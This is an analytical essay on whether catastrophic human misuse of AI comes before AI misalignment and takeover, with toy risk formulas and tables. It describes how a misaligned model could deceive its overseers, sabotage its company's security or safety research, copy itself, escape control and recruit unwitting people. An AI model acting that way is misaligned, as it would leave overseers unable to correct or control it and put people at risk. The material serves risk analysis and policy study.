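# Misuse first, misalignment later: the claimed order of catastrophic AI risks

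## The claim and where it comes from

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in at least two ways. People could use AI systems to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a country's electricity supply. AI systems could also act against the people who build and use them, and in the extreme case take control from humanity. Many researchers and AI companies expect that people will be able to cause catastrophes with AI before AI systems can take power on their own, and that the danger from the systems themselves will later become the larger one.

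### Terms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper takes to mean a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) In misuse, the adversary is the user, who intentionally instructs an AI system to do harm that its developer did not want. For example, a hacker might get a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper's example is a system that gives its human overseers confident answers that stand up to checking, although it knows they are wrong.

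The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes. If an AI system that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, Shah and colleagues call that a mistake, with no adversary involved. They read the word broadly, so a model that picked up a harmful bias in training, something like an instinct, still counts as misaligned. They sort harms this way because keeping a dangerous ability away from criminals takes different measures than controlling an untrustworthy AI system, and they warn that real cases can combine misuse and misalignment.

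Their definition of misuse is slightly too narrow for a claim about order because it covers only uses that go against the developer's wishes. It leaves out a government that builds its own model and turns it on its own citizens, though that government is plainly a human adversary. For the claim, misuse has to mean any deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Misalignment likewise covers any case in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer or user intended.

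Takeover is the extreme outcome of misalignment, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. An AI agent that knowingly breaks into one company's servers against its instructions is misaligned, but the break-in is not a takeover.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had:

uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with existing tools)

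Uplift is only what a model adds to what a person could already do, so a chatbot that recites a textbook chapter offers almost nothing to someone who owns the textbook, however alarming the chapter. The same answer can help a beginner a great deal and a specialist not at all, so a figure for uplift means little unless we know who was being helped.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says that an AI system needs stronger safeguards. To set one, Google DeepMind starts with concrete accounts of how someone could use AI to do severe harm. Evaluators then build tasks that approximate the abilities such a person would need from the model, and tie the threshold to a score on those tasks. While a model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once the model scores above it, the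 developer can no longer argue this and has to show that the safeguards hold by asking testers to try to break them.

### Two halves

The claim has two parts, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that catastrophic misuse requires less capable AI than an AI takeover does. The second is that the risk from misalignment keeps rising as AI systems become more capable, until it exceeds the risk from misuse.

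Statements of the first half of the claim, that misuse comes first, are easy to find. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* suggests that many of the most dangerous capabilities might arrive before full transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Part of the reasoning is that AI help with weapon design or cyber operations is software, which meets fewer obstacles than a technology that depends on new hardware.

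The second half of the claim, that misalignment risk comes later, has support in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy. The article predicts that misalignment will become plausible before most of the risk from it is present. If so, misaligned systems could exist for some time while still too weak to do enormous damage, and finding one would not by itself refute the claimed order.

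### Statements of the claim, 2022 to 2026

An early and unusually blunt version of the first half of the claim came from yieldthought (2022), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argued that people worried too much about misalignment. (The high-order bit is the digit that contributes most to a binary number.) Yieldthought reasoned that AI progresses in increments and that each new ability belongs briefly to one research group before everyone has it. Before anyone builds true AGI, then, people will have a system that falls just short of it, and some will use it for harm. The evidence came from image generators. OpenAI had stopped users of DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but people promptly made both when Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download,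 came out. This is good evidence that some users will do whatever a developer forbids, but it is little evidence about whether the resulting harm would be catastrophic.

In the comments, yieldthought argued that misuse comes first because misalignment becomes a serious problem only when people can no longer verify what an AI system produces, and people can do harm with much simpler systems. For example, people can already use Stable Diffusion to hurt others, though nobody seriously suspects that its pictures conceal a plot.

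The post also made a point about probability. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had put at 15% the chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future potential through loss of control of AGI, supposing that AGI arrived by 2070. yieldthought objected that this figure quietly assumes humanity gets that far:

P(misalignment catastrophe) = P(misalignment catastrophe, if humanity survives misuse) × P(humanity survives misuse)

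On this reading, 15% is only the first factor. yieldthought put the overall risk at "well below 5%" for three reasons: humanity might not survive misuse, the work of preventing misuse might solve much of the alignment problem, or trouble from misuse might slow AI research past 2070. Together, these would have to remove more than two thirds of the original risk. The post and its comments give no estimate for any of them, so the argument's structure is more persuasive than its final figure.

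yieldthought accepted only half of what people now usually claim. On this view deliberate harm comes earlier and is also the larger danger, and a society that learned to prevent it would almost certainly have learned to prevent misalignment too. One commenter replied that misuse of weaker systems could remove the later danger only if it were itself an existential catastrophe, which the commenter doubted. yieldthought answered with a thought experiment. Suppose someone tells every new AI model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. Surely that goes wrong at least somewhat earlier than it would with innocent instructions? A commenter thought the two failures would come extremely close together, so that preventing the deliberate one would buy little extra time.

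The idea reached the United States Senate on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks into three bands of time:

- Short-term risks were already present or imminent, and included bias, privacy and misinformation.
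- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with them, above all in biology.
- Long-term risks would come as AI systems gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the extreme end.

He gave no date for the last band and called its risks "abstract and distant". The band covered misuse as well as misalignment, since he noted that people could misuse highly autonomous systems.

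Amodei supported his claim about medium-term risks with a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. The study examined whether AI models could supply the steps toward a biological weapon that a person cannot learn from Google or textbooks. It found that models could supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that systems could supply all of them within two to three years if developers put no safeguards in place.

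Amodei based the extrapolation on growth in the resources behind AI. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms roughly doubled every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. Growth that fast shows that models were going to improve quickly, but not how much improvement would close the remaining gaps in a would-be attacker's knowledge. The senators could not check this themselves because Amodei, for understandable reasons, described the biological findings only in general terms.

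His spoken answers put the bands closer together in time than the written text did. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he says the risks from truly autonomous models are more than two to three years away, but adds that it "might not be a whole lot more than that". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, testified beside him and was less definite. Bengio named malicious users and misaligned systems together as sources of severe risk, and said the timeline could be a few years or a couple of decades.

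A month later the order came up in a more technical discussion. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad (2023), the computer scientist David Dalrymple, went through thirteen obstacles to safe AI and sketched how his research programme might deal with each. His plan relies on mathematical proofs that an AI system's proposals meet a safety specification. A reader asked whether the harm people do with AI, as with any tool, wasn't separate from alignment. davidad replied that he cared about avoiding catastrophe by any route, and that in practice misuse has to come first, because catastrophic misuse becomes viable "at a lower tech level" than catastrophic accidents. He offered no argument for this, and "accidents" is a looser word than misalignment. Still, his research is aimed at the dangers of superintelligence, so he was hardly trying to play them down.

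By June 2026 Amodei thought the first stage had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier AI posed very real risks to cybersecurity that could disrupt finance, infrastructure and national security. Biological risks "may soon follow", he added, and serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

| Danger | Amodei in July 2023 | Amodei in June 2026 |
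|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberspace | Within two to three years, with less emphasis than biology | Already present |
| Misuse of biology | Within two to three years, the main concern | May soon follow |
| Autonomous AI systems | Later, with no date; in his spoken answer, perhaps not much later | May not be far behind biology |

The 2023 forecast did fairly well by Amodei's own later account, though not in the way he had expected. Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026. With about a month of that window left, he was still describing biological risk as something to come. Cyber risk, which Anthropic had only suspected might develop in a similar way, arrived first. Arrival here means that a dangerous ability exists, whether or not anyone has caused a catastrophe with it. In a footnote, Amodei says that truly severe biological risks may nevertheless be much harder to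 manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater.

The gap between misuse and autonomy risks shrank too, but it is hard to say by how much. The change is large compared with his written testimony, which called autonomy risks "distant" and gave no date, whereas he later expected them to follow closely after biological risks. It is much smaller compared with what he told the senators aloud. He never gave the gap in years. By 2026 he wanted compulsory testing for misuse and loss of control at the same time, which suggests that he did not expect to have long to deal with one before the other. These views of one man who runs one AI company show how a prominent version of the claim changed, but his repeating it is not further evidence that it is true.

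### What has to be true

For the whole claim to hold, at least seven things have to be true:

1. Misuse and misalignment are distinct enough that one can usually say which of them is behind a given catastrophe.
2. A person who wants to cause a catastrophe needs less capable AI than a misaligned AI system needs for a takeover.
3. Such people exist, can get hold of capable enough systems, and can get past the safeguards.
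4. AI systems reach the level that makes misuse catastrophic noticeably before they reach the level that makes takeover possible.
5. Misaligned systems do not cause a catastrophe in the meantime by some route short of takeover.
6. Misalignment risk grows with capability, faster than people get better at aligning and controlling AI systems.
7. Misuse risk falls, levels off or grows more slowly, so that misalignment risk can overtake it.

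yieldthought could accept the first five and would reject the conclusion that misalignment ends up as the larger danger. The commenter who expected the two failures to come almost together was questioning the fourth, and that premise is weaker than it may look. Shah and colleagues assume that AI ability will not jump far ahead in one step if the computing power and research effort behind it grow gradually. They make no such assumption about the calendar. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, and that the resulting feedback loop will drastically speed up progress. In that case AI systems could pass through every intermediate level of ability, in the expected order, and still leave people very little time between catastrophic misuse and takeover.

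## What "sooner" and "larger" can mean

People who say that misuse comes sooner may mean at an earlier date or at a lower level of capability. In *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, yieldthought wrote that deliberate harm becomes a problem "earlier", which is about dates. davidad remarked that catastrophic misuse becomes viable at a lower level of technology, which is about capability and does not imply a date. "Larger" is even less precise. The larger risk could be the one that is more probable this year, the one that is more probable over the coming decades, or the one that would kill more people.

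The claim can be about any of five quantities:

- the capability level at which a harm first becomes possible
- the date of the first serious event
- yearly risk, the probability that the harm happens within one particular year
- summed risk, the probability that it has happened by a given date, which builds up from all the yearly risks until then
- expected loss, the probability of the harm multiplied by how bad it would be, for example in deaths

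Misuse can be ahead on some of these while misalignment is ahead on others.

The date of the first serious event depends on what counts as serious. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite laws in California and New York that set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population, and "existential" for those from which humanity never recovers its potential. An attack that killed 10 million people would exceed the legal threshold by a factor of 200,000 but fall short of Grey and Segerie's threshold for "catastrophic" by a factor of about 80. Anyone who applies the legal threshold to misuse but counts misalignment only once there is a full takeover will find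 that misuse comes first almost by definition.

Yearly and summed risk can also point in opposite directions. The economist Li Gan explains the arithmetic in terms of a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is then

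1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%

The result is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again. When risks are small, simply adding them is close enough. A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 10% over five years, while a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 20% over twenty years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth raises the yearly risk but can still lower the total risk, because society gets sooner to the point where it spends heavily on safety.

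Comparing risks by expected loss requires a common unit. Deaths are the obvious one, but a death count misses the loss in a world where people survive under the permanent control of AI systems. Redwood Research uses takeover as the unit. Calling a set of risks "as bad as" 0.25% of a takeover means that one would accept a 0.25% chance of takeover to eliminate them. This allows lesser harms from misaligned systems to count without treating each one as a takeover. However, two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how many small harms equal one takeover.

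### From capability to dates

Suppose AI capability is measured on a single scale, and catastrophic misuse becomes possible at 40 points and AI takeover at 60. If AI systems gain 5 points a year, misuse becomes possible four years before takeover. If they gain 40 points a year, misuse still comes first, but by only six months.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general form of this conversion. They draw risk as a curve over time and take the area under it as the total. The same area can be worked out by level of technology:

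summed risk ≈ sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent at that level)

If the yearly risk from misuse stays at 1% from 40 to 60 points, the cumulative risk over that stretch is about 4% on the slow path and about 0.5% on the fast path.

Faster progress reduces only the part of the risk that depends on time, though. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to the next level of capability, which is the same however quickly the step is taken. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same distinction and treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a step. Misuse risk seems to be mostly the kind that grows with time, since each further year gives attackers another year to try. Misalignment plausibly involves a good deal of both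 kinds. If so, a fast path lowers total misuse risk more than total takeover risk, and misalignment becomes the larger risk at a lower level of capability.

The discussion so far assumes that capability is one number. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the risk from misuse depend on what a system can do, what it has access to, how harmful its user's aims are and how weak the safeguards are. For autonomous misalignment, they replace the user's aims with the system's degree of misalignment and add autonomy, persistence and strategic competence. They offer this as a sketch, without numbers. Separating the factors makes it clear that a developer could make its systems much more autonomous without making them much better at biology. The claim that misuse needs less capable AI then has no single meaning, because a system can have enough of one ability for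 misuse but too little of another.

Even on a single scale, a harm that is possible has not yet happened. The physician John Sotos works out how long the wait might be in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), with a model he first built in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017). Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The time by which there is an even chance that one of them has done it is

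median wait = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If each of 3,000 such people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of committing catastrophic misuse, the median wait is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. Catastrophic misuse could therefore be possible long before anyone commits it, and a takeover that needed much more capable AI could still happen first.

Access can also change which risk comes first. A company usually runs its newest system internally before outsiders can use it, and attackers are limited to the systems they can get. A misaligned system might therefore attempt a takeover before any attacker has used it.

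### Two formulas for yearly risk

For misuse, yearly risk is approximately

yearly misuse risk ≈ actors with access × P(an actor tries that year) × P(an attempt succeeds)

If 10,000 actors each have a one in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is on average one attempt a year and the yearly risk is about 0.5%. Doubling both the number of actors and the chance of success raises the risk to about 2%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the expected number of successful attacks, which is close to the probability of at least one only when it is small. The exact probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of actors and p is the chance that a given actor both tries and succeeds, provided the actors are independent. They would not be independent if they could all use the same published way around a model's safeguards.

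The three factors can change by quite different amounts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) applies a longer version of this formula to epidemics started by lone attackers. If future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, he estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to roughly 1%, mainly because he expects the newly able people to be less inclined to try. His 90% range for the 1% figure runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, so the comparison is more useful for showing how the formula behaves than for estimating the risk.

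*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise assesses the attempt and success rates of catastrophic terrorism separately. It rates one route from conflict to terrorism, which it calls capability transfer, as highly likely to raise the success rate but unlikely to raise the attempt rate.

The number of actors with access to a model depends partly on how its developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues account for this by applying a multiplier to the harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower for a model restricted to vetted users. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Their values are illustrative, and they conclude that the evidence for biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

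Takeover risk has a different shape:

yearly takeover risk = P(a misaligned system is in use that year) × P(it tries to take over and succeeds)

If the chance of such a system is 1%, and the chance that it would try to take over and succeed is also 1%, the yearly risk is 0.01%. Most attempts to estimate takeover risk multiply a longer chain of conditional probabilities. For example, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts with the probability that it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system, and ends with the probability that misaligned systems disempower humanity. He gets about 5%, but low and high guesses for the individual premises give results from about 1% to 40%.

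Redwood Research gives a reason to expect this product to grow quickly. As AI systems become more capable, they become more likely to be seriously misaligned, people give them more freedom to act, and they get better at gaining power. If each of those three factors doubles, the product goes up eightfold.

Sotos uses the same formula for takeover as for misuse, counting a superintelligence as one more actor who could end civilisation. He finds that adding it to 3,000 dangerous people shortens the median time until civilisation ends by only 28 days. The change is this small almost entirely because he gives the superintelligence the same one-in-a-million yearly chance as a person. Sotos also tries a superintelligence with a 5% chance each year, which he equates to 50,000 people at one in a million. By the same arithmetic, though, his 3,000 people pose a yearly risk of 0.3%, so this superintelligence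 would be about 17 times as dangerous as all of them together. Sotos replies that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a nearer and likelier prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. That forecast may be right, but the formula provides no evidence for or against it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose misuse risk is 0.5% in year 0, rises evenly to 2% in year 3, falls evenly to 0.5% in year 8 and stays there. Each misuse catastrophe kills 10 million people. Takeover risk is 0.01% in year 0 and doubles every year, and a takeover kills all 8 billion people. These numbers are not estimates of the real risks. The summed columns simply add the yearly risks, and the expected deaths are for that year only.

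| Year | Misuse, yearly | Takeover, yearly | Misuse, summed | Takeover, summed | Expected deaths, misuse | Expected deaths, takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 3.0% | 0.07% | 150,000 | 3.2 million |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.08% | 5.0% | 0.15% | 200,000 | 6.4 million |
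| 4 | 1.7% | 0.16% | 6.7% | 0.31% | 170,000 | 12.8 million |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.32% | 8.1% | 0.63% | 140,000 | 25.6 million |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.64% | 9.2% | 1.27% | 110,000 | 51.2 million |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1.28% | 10.0% | 2.55% | 80,000 | 102.4 million |
| 8 | 0.5% | 2.56% | 10.5% | 5.11% | 50,000 | 204.8 million |
| 9 | 0.5% | 5.12% | 11.0% | 10.23% | 50,000 | 409.6 million |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10.24% | 11.5% | 20.47% | 50,000 | 819.2 million |

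Misalignment is the larger danger from year 7 when measured by yearly risk, from year 10 by summed risk, and from year 0 by expected deaths. In year 0 a misuse catastrophe is 50 times as probable as a takeover, but a takeover kills 800 times as many people, so misuse would have to be more than 800 times as probable to lead on expected deaths. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about which danger is larger in year 3, if one is comparing probabilities and the other expected deaths.

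Gan's conversion turns the summed figures for year 10 into probabilities of about 10.9% for misuse and 18.5% for takeover, without changing which is larger. If the two dangers are independent, there is about an 81% chance that neither catastrophe has happened by the end of year 9. So although misuse has the higher summed risk throughout those nine years, the first catastrophe of either kind may well be a takeover.

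Adding up the two risks separately ignores yieldthought's point that humanity has to survive misuse before it can face a takeover. That makes little difference here, because an attack that kills 10 million people still leaves nearly everyone exposed to a later takeover.

The crossover dates are very sensitive to how fast takeover risk grows. If it doubles every two years instead of every year, with everything else unchanged, misalignment exceeds misuse in yearly risk from year 12 and in summed risk only from year 18. It still leads in expected deaths from year 0. Nobody has measured the doubling time, and no doubling time can hold forever. With yearly doubling, the risk would pass 100% in year 14, so growth would have to slow before then.

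### Peaking and overtaking

A peak in misuse risk and misalignment risk overtaking it are separate events, though people sometimes describe them as one. Misuse risk has peaked only if it later falls. Misalignment risk can overtake it even if misuse risk never falls, as long as misalignment risk grows faster for long enough.

Suppose that misuse risk in the example stays at 2% from year 3 on instead of falling. Misalignment then has the higher yearly risk from year 8 instead of year 7, and the higher summed risk from year 10, as before. If misuse risk instead keeps rising by half a percentage point every year, misalignment still has the higher yearly risk from year 9 and the higher summed risk from year 11. Someone who doubts that society will ever control misuse can therefore still believe that misalignment will become the larger danger. Misuse risk could also peak and still remain the larger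 of the two if takeover risk grew slowly or stopped growing.

Risk can peak only when it is measured per year. Cumulative risk never falls, because the probability that a catastrophe has happened by a given date cannot shrink as the date moves later.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe one way a yearly risk could rise and then fall. As a society gets richer, extra consumption is worth less to it and survival is worth more, so it gives up more consumption for safety. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for things that get worse and then better as a country develops. Their model covers the danger from technology as a whole, so misuse of AI may or may not follow such a curve. They also show that long-term survival requires the yearly risk to keep falling towards zero, quickly enough that its sum over all future years is finite. In the example, misuse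 risk falls by three quarters from its peak and then stays at 0.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more misuse catastrophe reaches 50% in about 139 years.

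## Why misuse should need less capability than takeover

The obvious argument for putting catastrophic misuse at a lower level of capability than takeover goes like this:

1. A catastrophe takes several things at once. Someone has to want it, stay with the project for months, know what to do, carry out the physical work, find money and materials, and keep other people from interfering.
2. In misuse, a person brings some of these along. The person has a goal, patience, a pair of hands and a legal identity, without which it is hard to rent a building or open a bank account.
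3. The model only has to fill in the steps the person cannot manage.
4. In a takeover, nobody is knowingly on the AI system's side. The system has to plan, hide what it is doing, gain resources and defeat the countermeasures of people who notice.
5. Failing at any one of these may be enough to stop it.
6. Misuse therefore needs less capable AI than takeover does.

A little notation shows how much premises 2 and 3 establish. Suppose a harm requires n abilities. Write rᵢ for the level of ability i that the harm requires, pᵢ for the person's level and mᵢ for the model's. The person and the model together succeed if

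max(pᵢ, mᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for every i

and the model alone succeeds if

mᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every i

Any model that meets the second condition also meets the first, because a person can hand the whole job to a model that could do it alone. So a model working with a person never needs to be more capable than a model causing the same harm alone. How much weaker it can be depends on what the person adds. Someone with the skills the model lacks can use a much weaker one. If the harm requires more of every ability than any human has, the person adds nothing and the two conditions coincide.

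This argument assumes that the model obeys the person misusing it and that both start from the same position, but either assumption may be false. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which holds back an attacker but not a misaligned model acting on its own. A model running inside its developer's network may also have access to things that no attacker can reach.

Premise 4 has decent support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, lists seven abilities of an AI system that are relevant to loss of control: acting on long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, knowing its own situation (for example, whether it is being tested), evading monitoring, persuading people, and making copies of itself. To cause loss of control, a system would need to combine several of these over long periods in the real world. Experts disagree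 on which combination would be enough.

To take over, a system would also need a tendency to use its abilities that way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes capability, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from propensity, what it tends to do in real use. Premise 4 is only about capability, but the two may be linked. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, thought it plausible that systems would seek power against people's wishes only once they were more capable, or pursued goals more consistently, than the systems of that time. If so, takeover requires capable AI for both the motive and the means, whereas in misuse a person supplies the motive.

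Premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because a person's help adds less when a system's abilities are correlated. Suppose a takeover has five requirements and a system has an 80% chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, the system meets all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a person reliably takes care of three, the system has to meet only two, and the chance rises to 64%. But the chances are surely not independent, since a system that plans well probably deceives well too. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance of meeting all five is 80% with or without the person's help.

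A failure also doesn't always end a takeover attempt. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a laboratory can shut down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to get rid of. Misuse also requires a chain of steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them fails overall. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, which concerns how much the person misusing the AI contributes.

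The argument is strongest for specialised systems. Carlsmith, writing about takeover, points out that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. No amount of skill at biology alone would let a system take over the world, but such a system could still be very useful to someone who wanted to spread a disease. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the view that specialised AI, particularly biology models, will pose massive risks if it advances.

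### Ability and motive

All this assumes that somebody wants to cause a catastrophe. Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, which rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Few people like that want to kill huge numbers of strangers. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide had the relevant skills in 2022.

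There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks even they could not have made or obtained one.

He worries that AI will break the link between ability and motive. A disturbed loner who wants to kill but lacks skill and discipline could become as capable as a trained virologist, who almost never wants to kill. If ability and motive are negatively correlated, people who gain the ability from AI are more inclined to use it than people who already had it. Righetti's estimate for GovAI assumes the opposite, that people who gain the ability would be less inclined to try.

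The risk depends heavily on how inclined the newly skilled people are to attempt a mass killing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30,000 people have the skill and one in a million of them makes an attempt each year. That is about one attempt every 33 years. Now suppose an AI system gives the skill to 3 million more people. If they are ten times as inclined to try as the first group, there would be about 30 attempts a year. If they are a tenth as inclined, there would be about one attempt every three years with the same AI system.

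Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone else make, is that few of the people who could carry out a biological attack will try. Unskilled attackers have the most to gain from AI's help, but they are mostly disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months of work even with an AI system explaining each step, and most such people lack the patience for that.

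He replies that this is "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for any reason or none. The objection also leaves out ideological terrorists, who will spend a great deal of time and effort on an attack, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Sooner or later, someone will probably want to kill as many people as possible, and one such case is enough.

The reply is convincing that an attack would happen eventually, but much less convincing that it would happen soon. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, and expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years. The objection's point about patience is awkward for the argument from lower requirements, which counts patience among the things the person supplies. If the typical attacker lacks it, either the attack fails or the AI system has to do more of the work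 itself, and a system that can run a months-long project with little supervision is much closer to what a takeover requires.

The essay's central thought experiment is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Amodei imagines as some 50 million AIs, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Misuse and takeover both involve these same AIs, and differ in how many are used. An attacker rents one or a few, while a takeover can draw on all of them.

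### Three cases

The table shows who supplies what in three situations.

| What the harm takes | Lone attacker with a chatbot | Skilled group with agents | Model alone inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Attacker | Group | Model |
| Persistence over months | Attacker | Mostly agents | Model |
| Specialist knowledge | Chatbot | Group and agents | Model |
| Physical work | Attacker, with coaching | Group | People it deceives or hires, or machines it controls |
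| Money and legal identity | Attacker | Group | The company's, or whatever it can obtain |
| Secrecy | Attacker | Group and agents | Model |
| Holding on to power afterwards | Not needed | Not needed for destruction | Model |

A chatbot that helps a lone attacker needs deep knowledge of one subject and the ability to work out what went wrong, but it doesn't need goals of its own or the ability to deceive anyone. Amodei compares this help to technical support that talks a confused customer through a computer problem, but over weeks or months.

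An attacker's main weakness is practical skill. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), non-experts are still held back by a lack of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on lack of skill as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb years before today's chatbots, which suggests that a determined person can get further alone than one might expect. But one success doesn't show how many others would fail, or how well the lesson applies to biology. Measurements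 of how much AI improves people's performance are better evidence than any single case.

A skilled group needs less help from AI. Aum Shinrikyo had trained people and managed to obtain nerve gas, but not a contagious agent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a very knowledgeable chatbot with no autonomy might be enough.

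Using agents lets a group attempt more, but the agents have to be more capable. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argues that misusing an agent will basically mean telling it to do something by itself. An agent that can do that for weeks without attracting attention already has several of the seven abilities associated with loss of control. The group can still restart an agent that gets stuck, pay its bills and decide when to act. But a few people can supervise only so many agents, so their share of the work shrinks as the operation grows, and the gap between the capability needed for misuse and for takeover narrows.

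A model needs far less capability to coach one person through one project than to take over the world on its own. Redwood Research breaks the path to takeover by a model inside a company into stages. While the model is doing its assigned work, it might quietly weaken the company's computer security or sabotage safety research. A more capable model might escape the company's control. Even if the company had been as reckless as possible and escape had been easy, the model would still have to out-compete humanity to gain power over the world. Redwood expects misalignment risk to climb quickly around the point where AI systems can replace much of human mental work.

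Still, premise 4 overstates the model's isolation. The model runs on the company's computers, it may be able to use the company's accounts, and employees may act on its suggestions because doing so is their job. Amodei notes that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met, and that AI systems could take control of existing robots. A misaligned model could therefore get physical work done and use someone else's legal identity without anyone meaning to provide either. It can't easily act in secret, though, because each person it involves might notice.

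The difference in the last row of the table is the hardest to avoid. A takeover has to last, while an attacker who wants destruction only has to stay ahead of the authorities until the damage is done. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that world domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction because it might require a position that no present or future attack could break.

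### Harms of equal size

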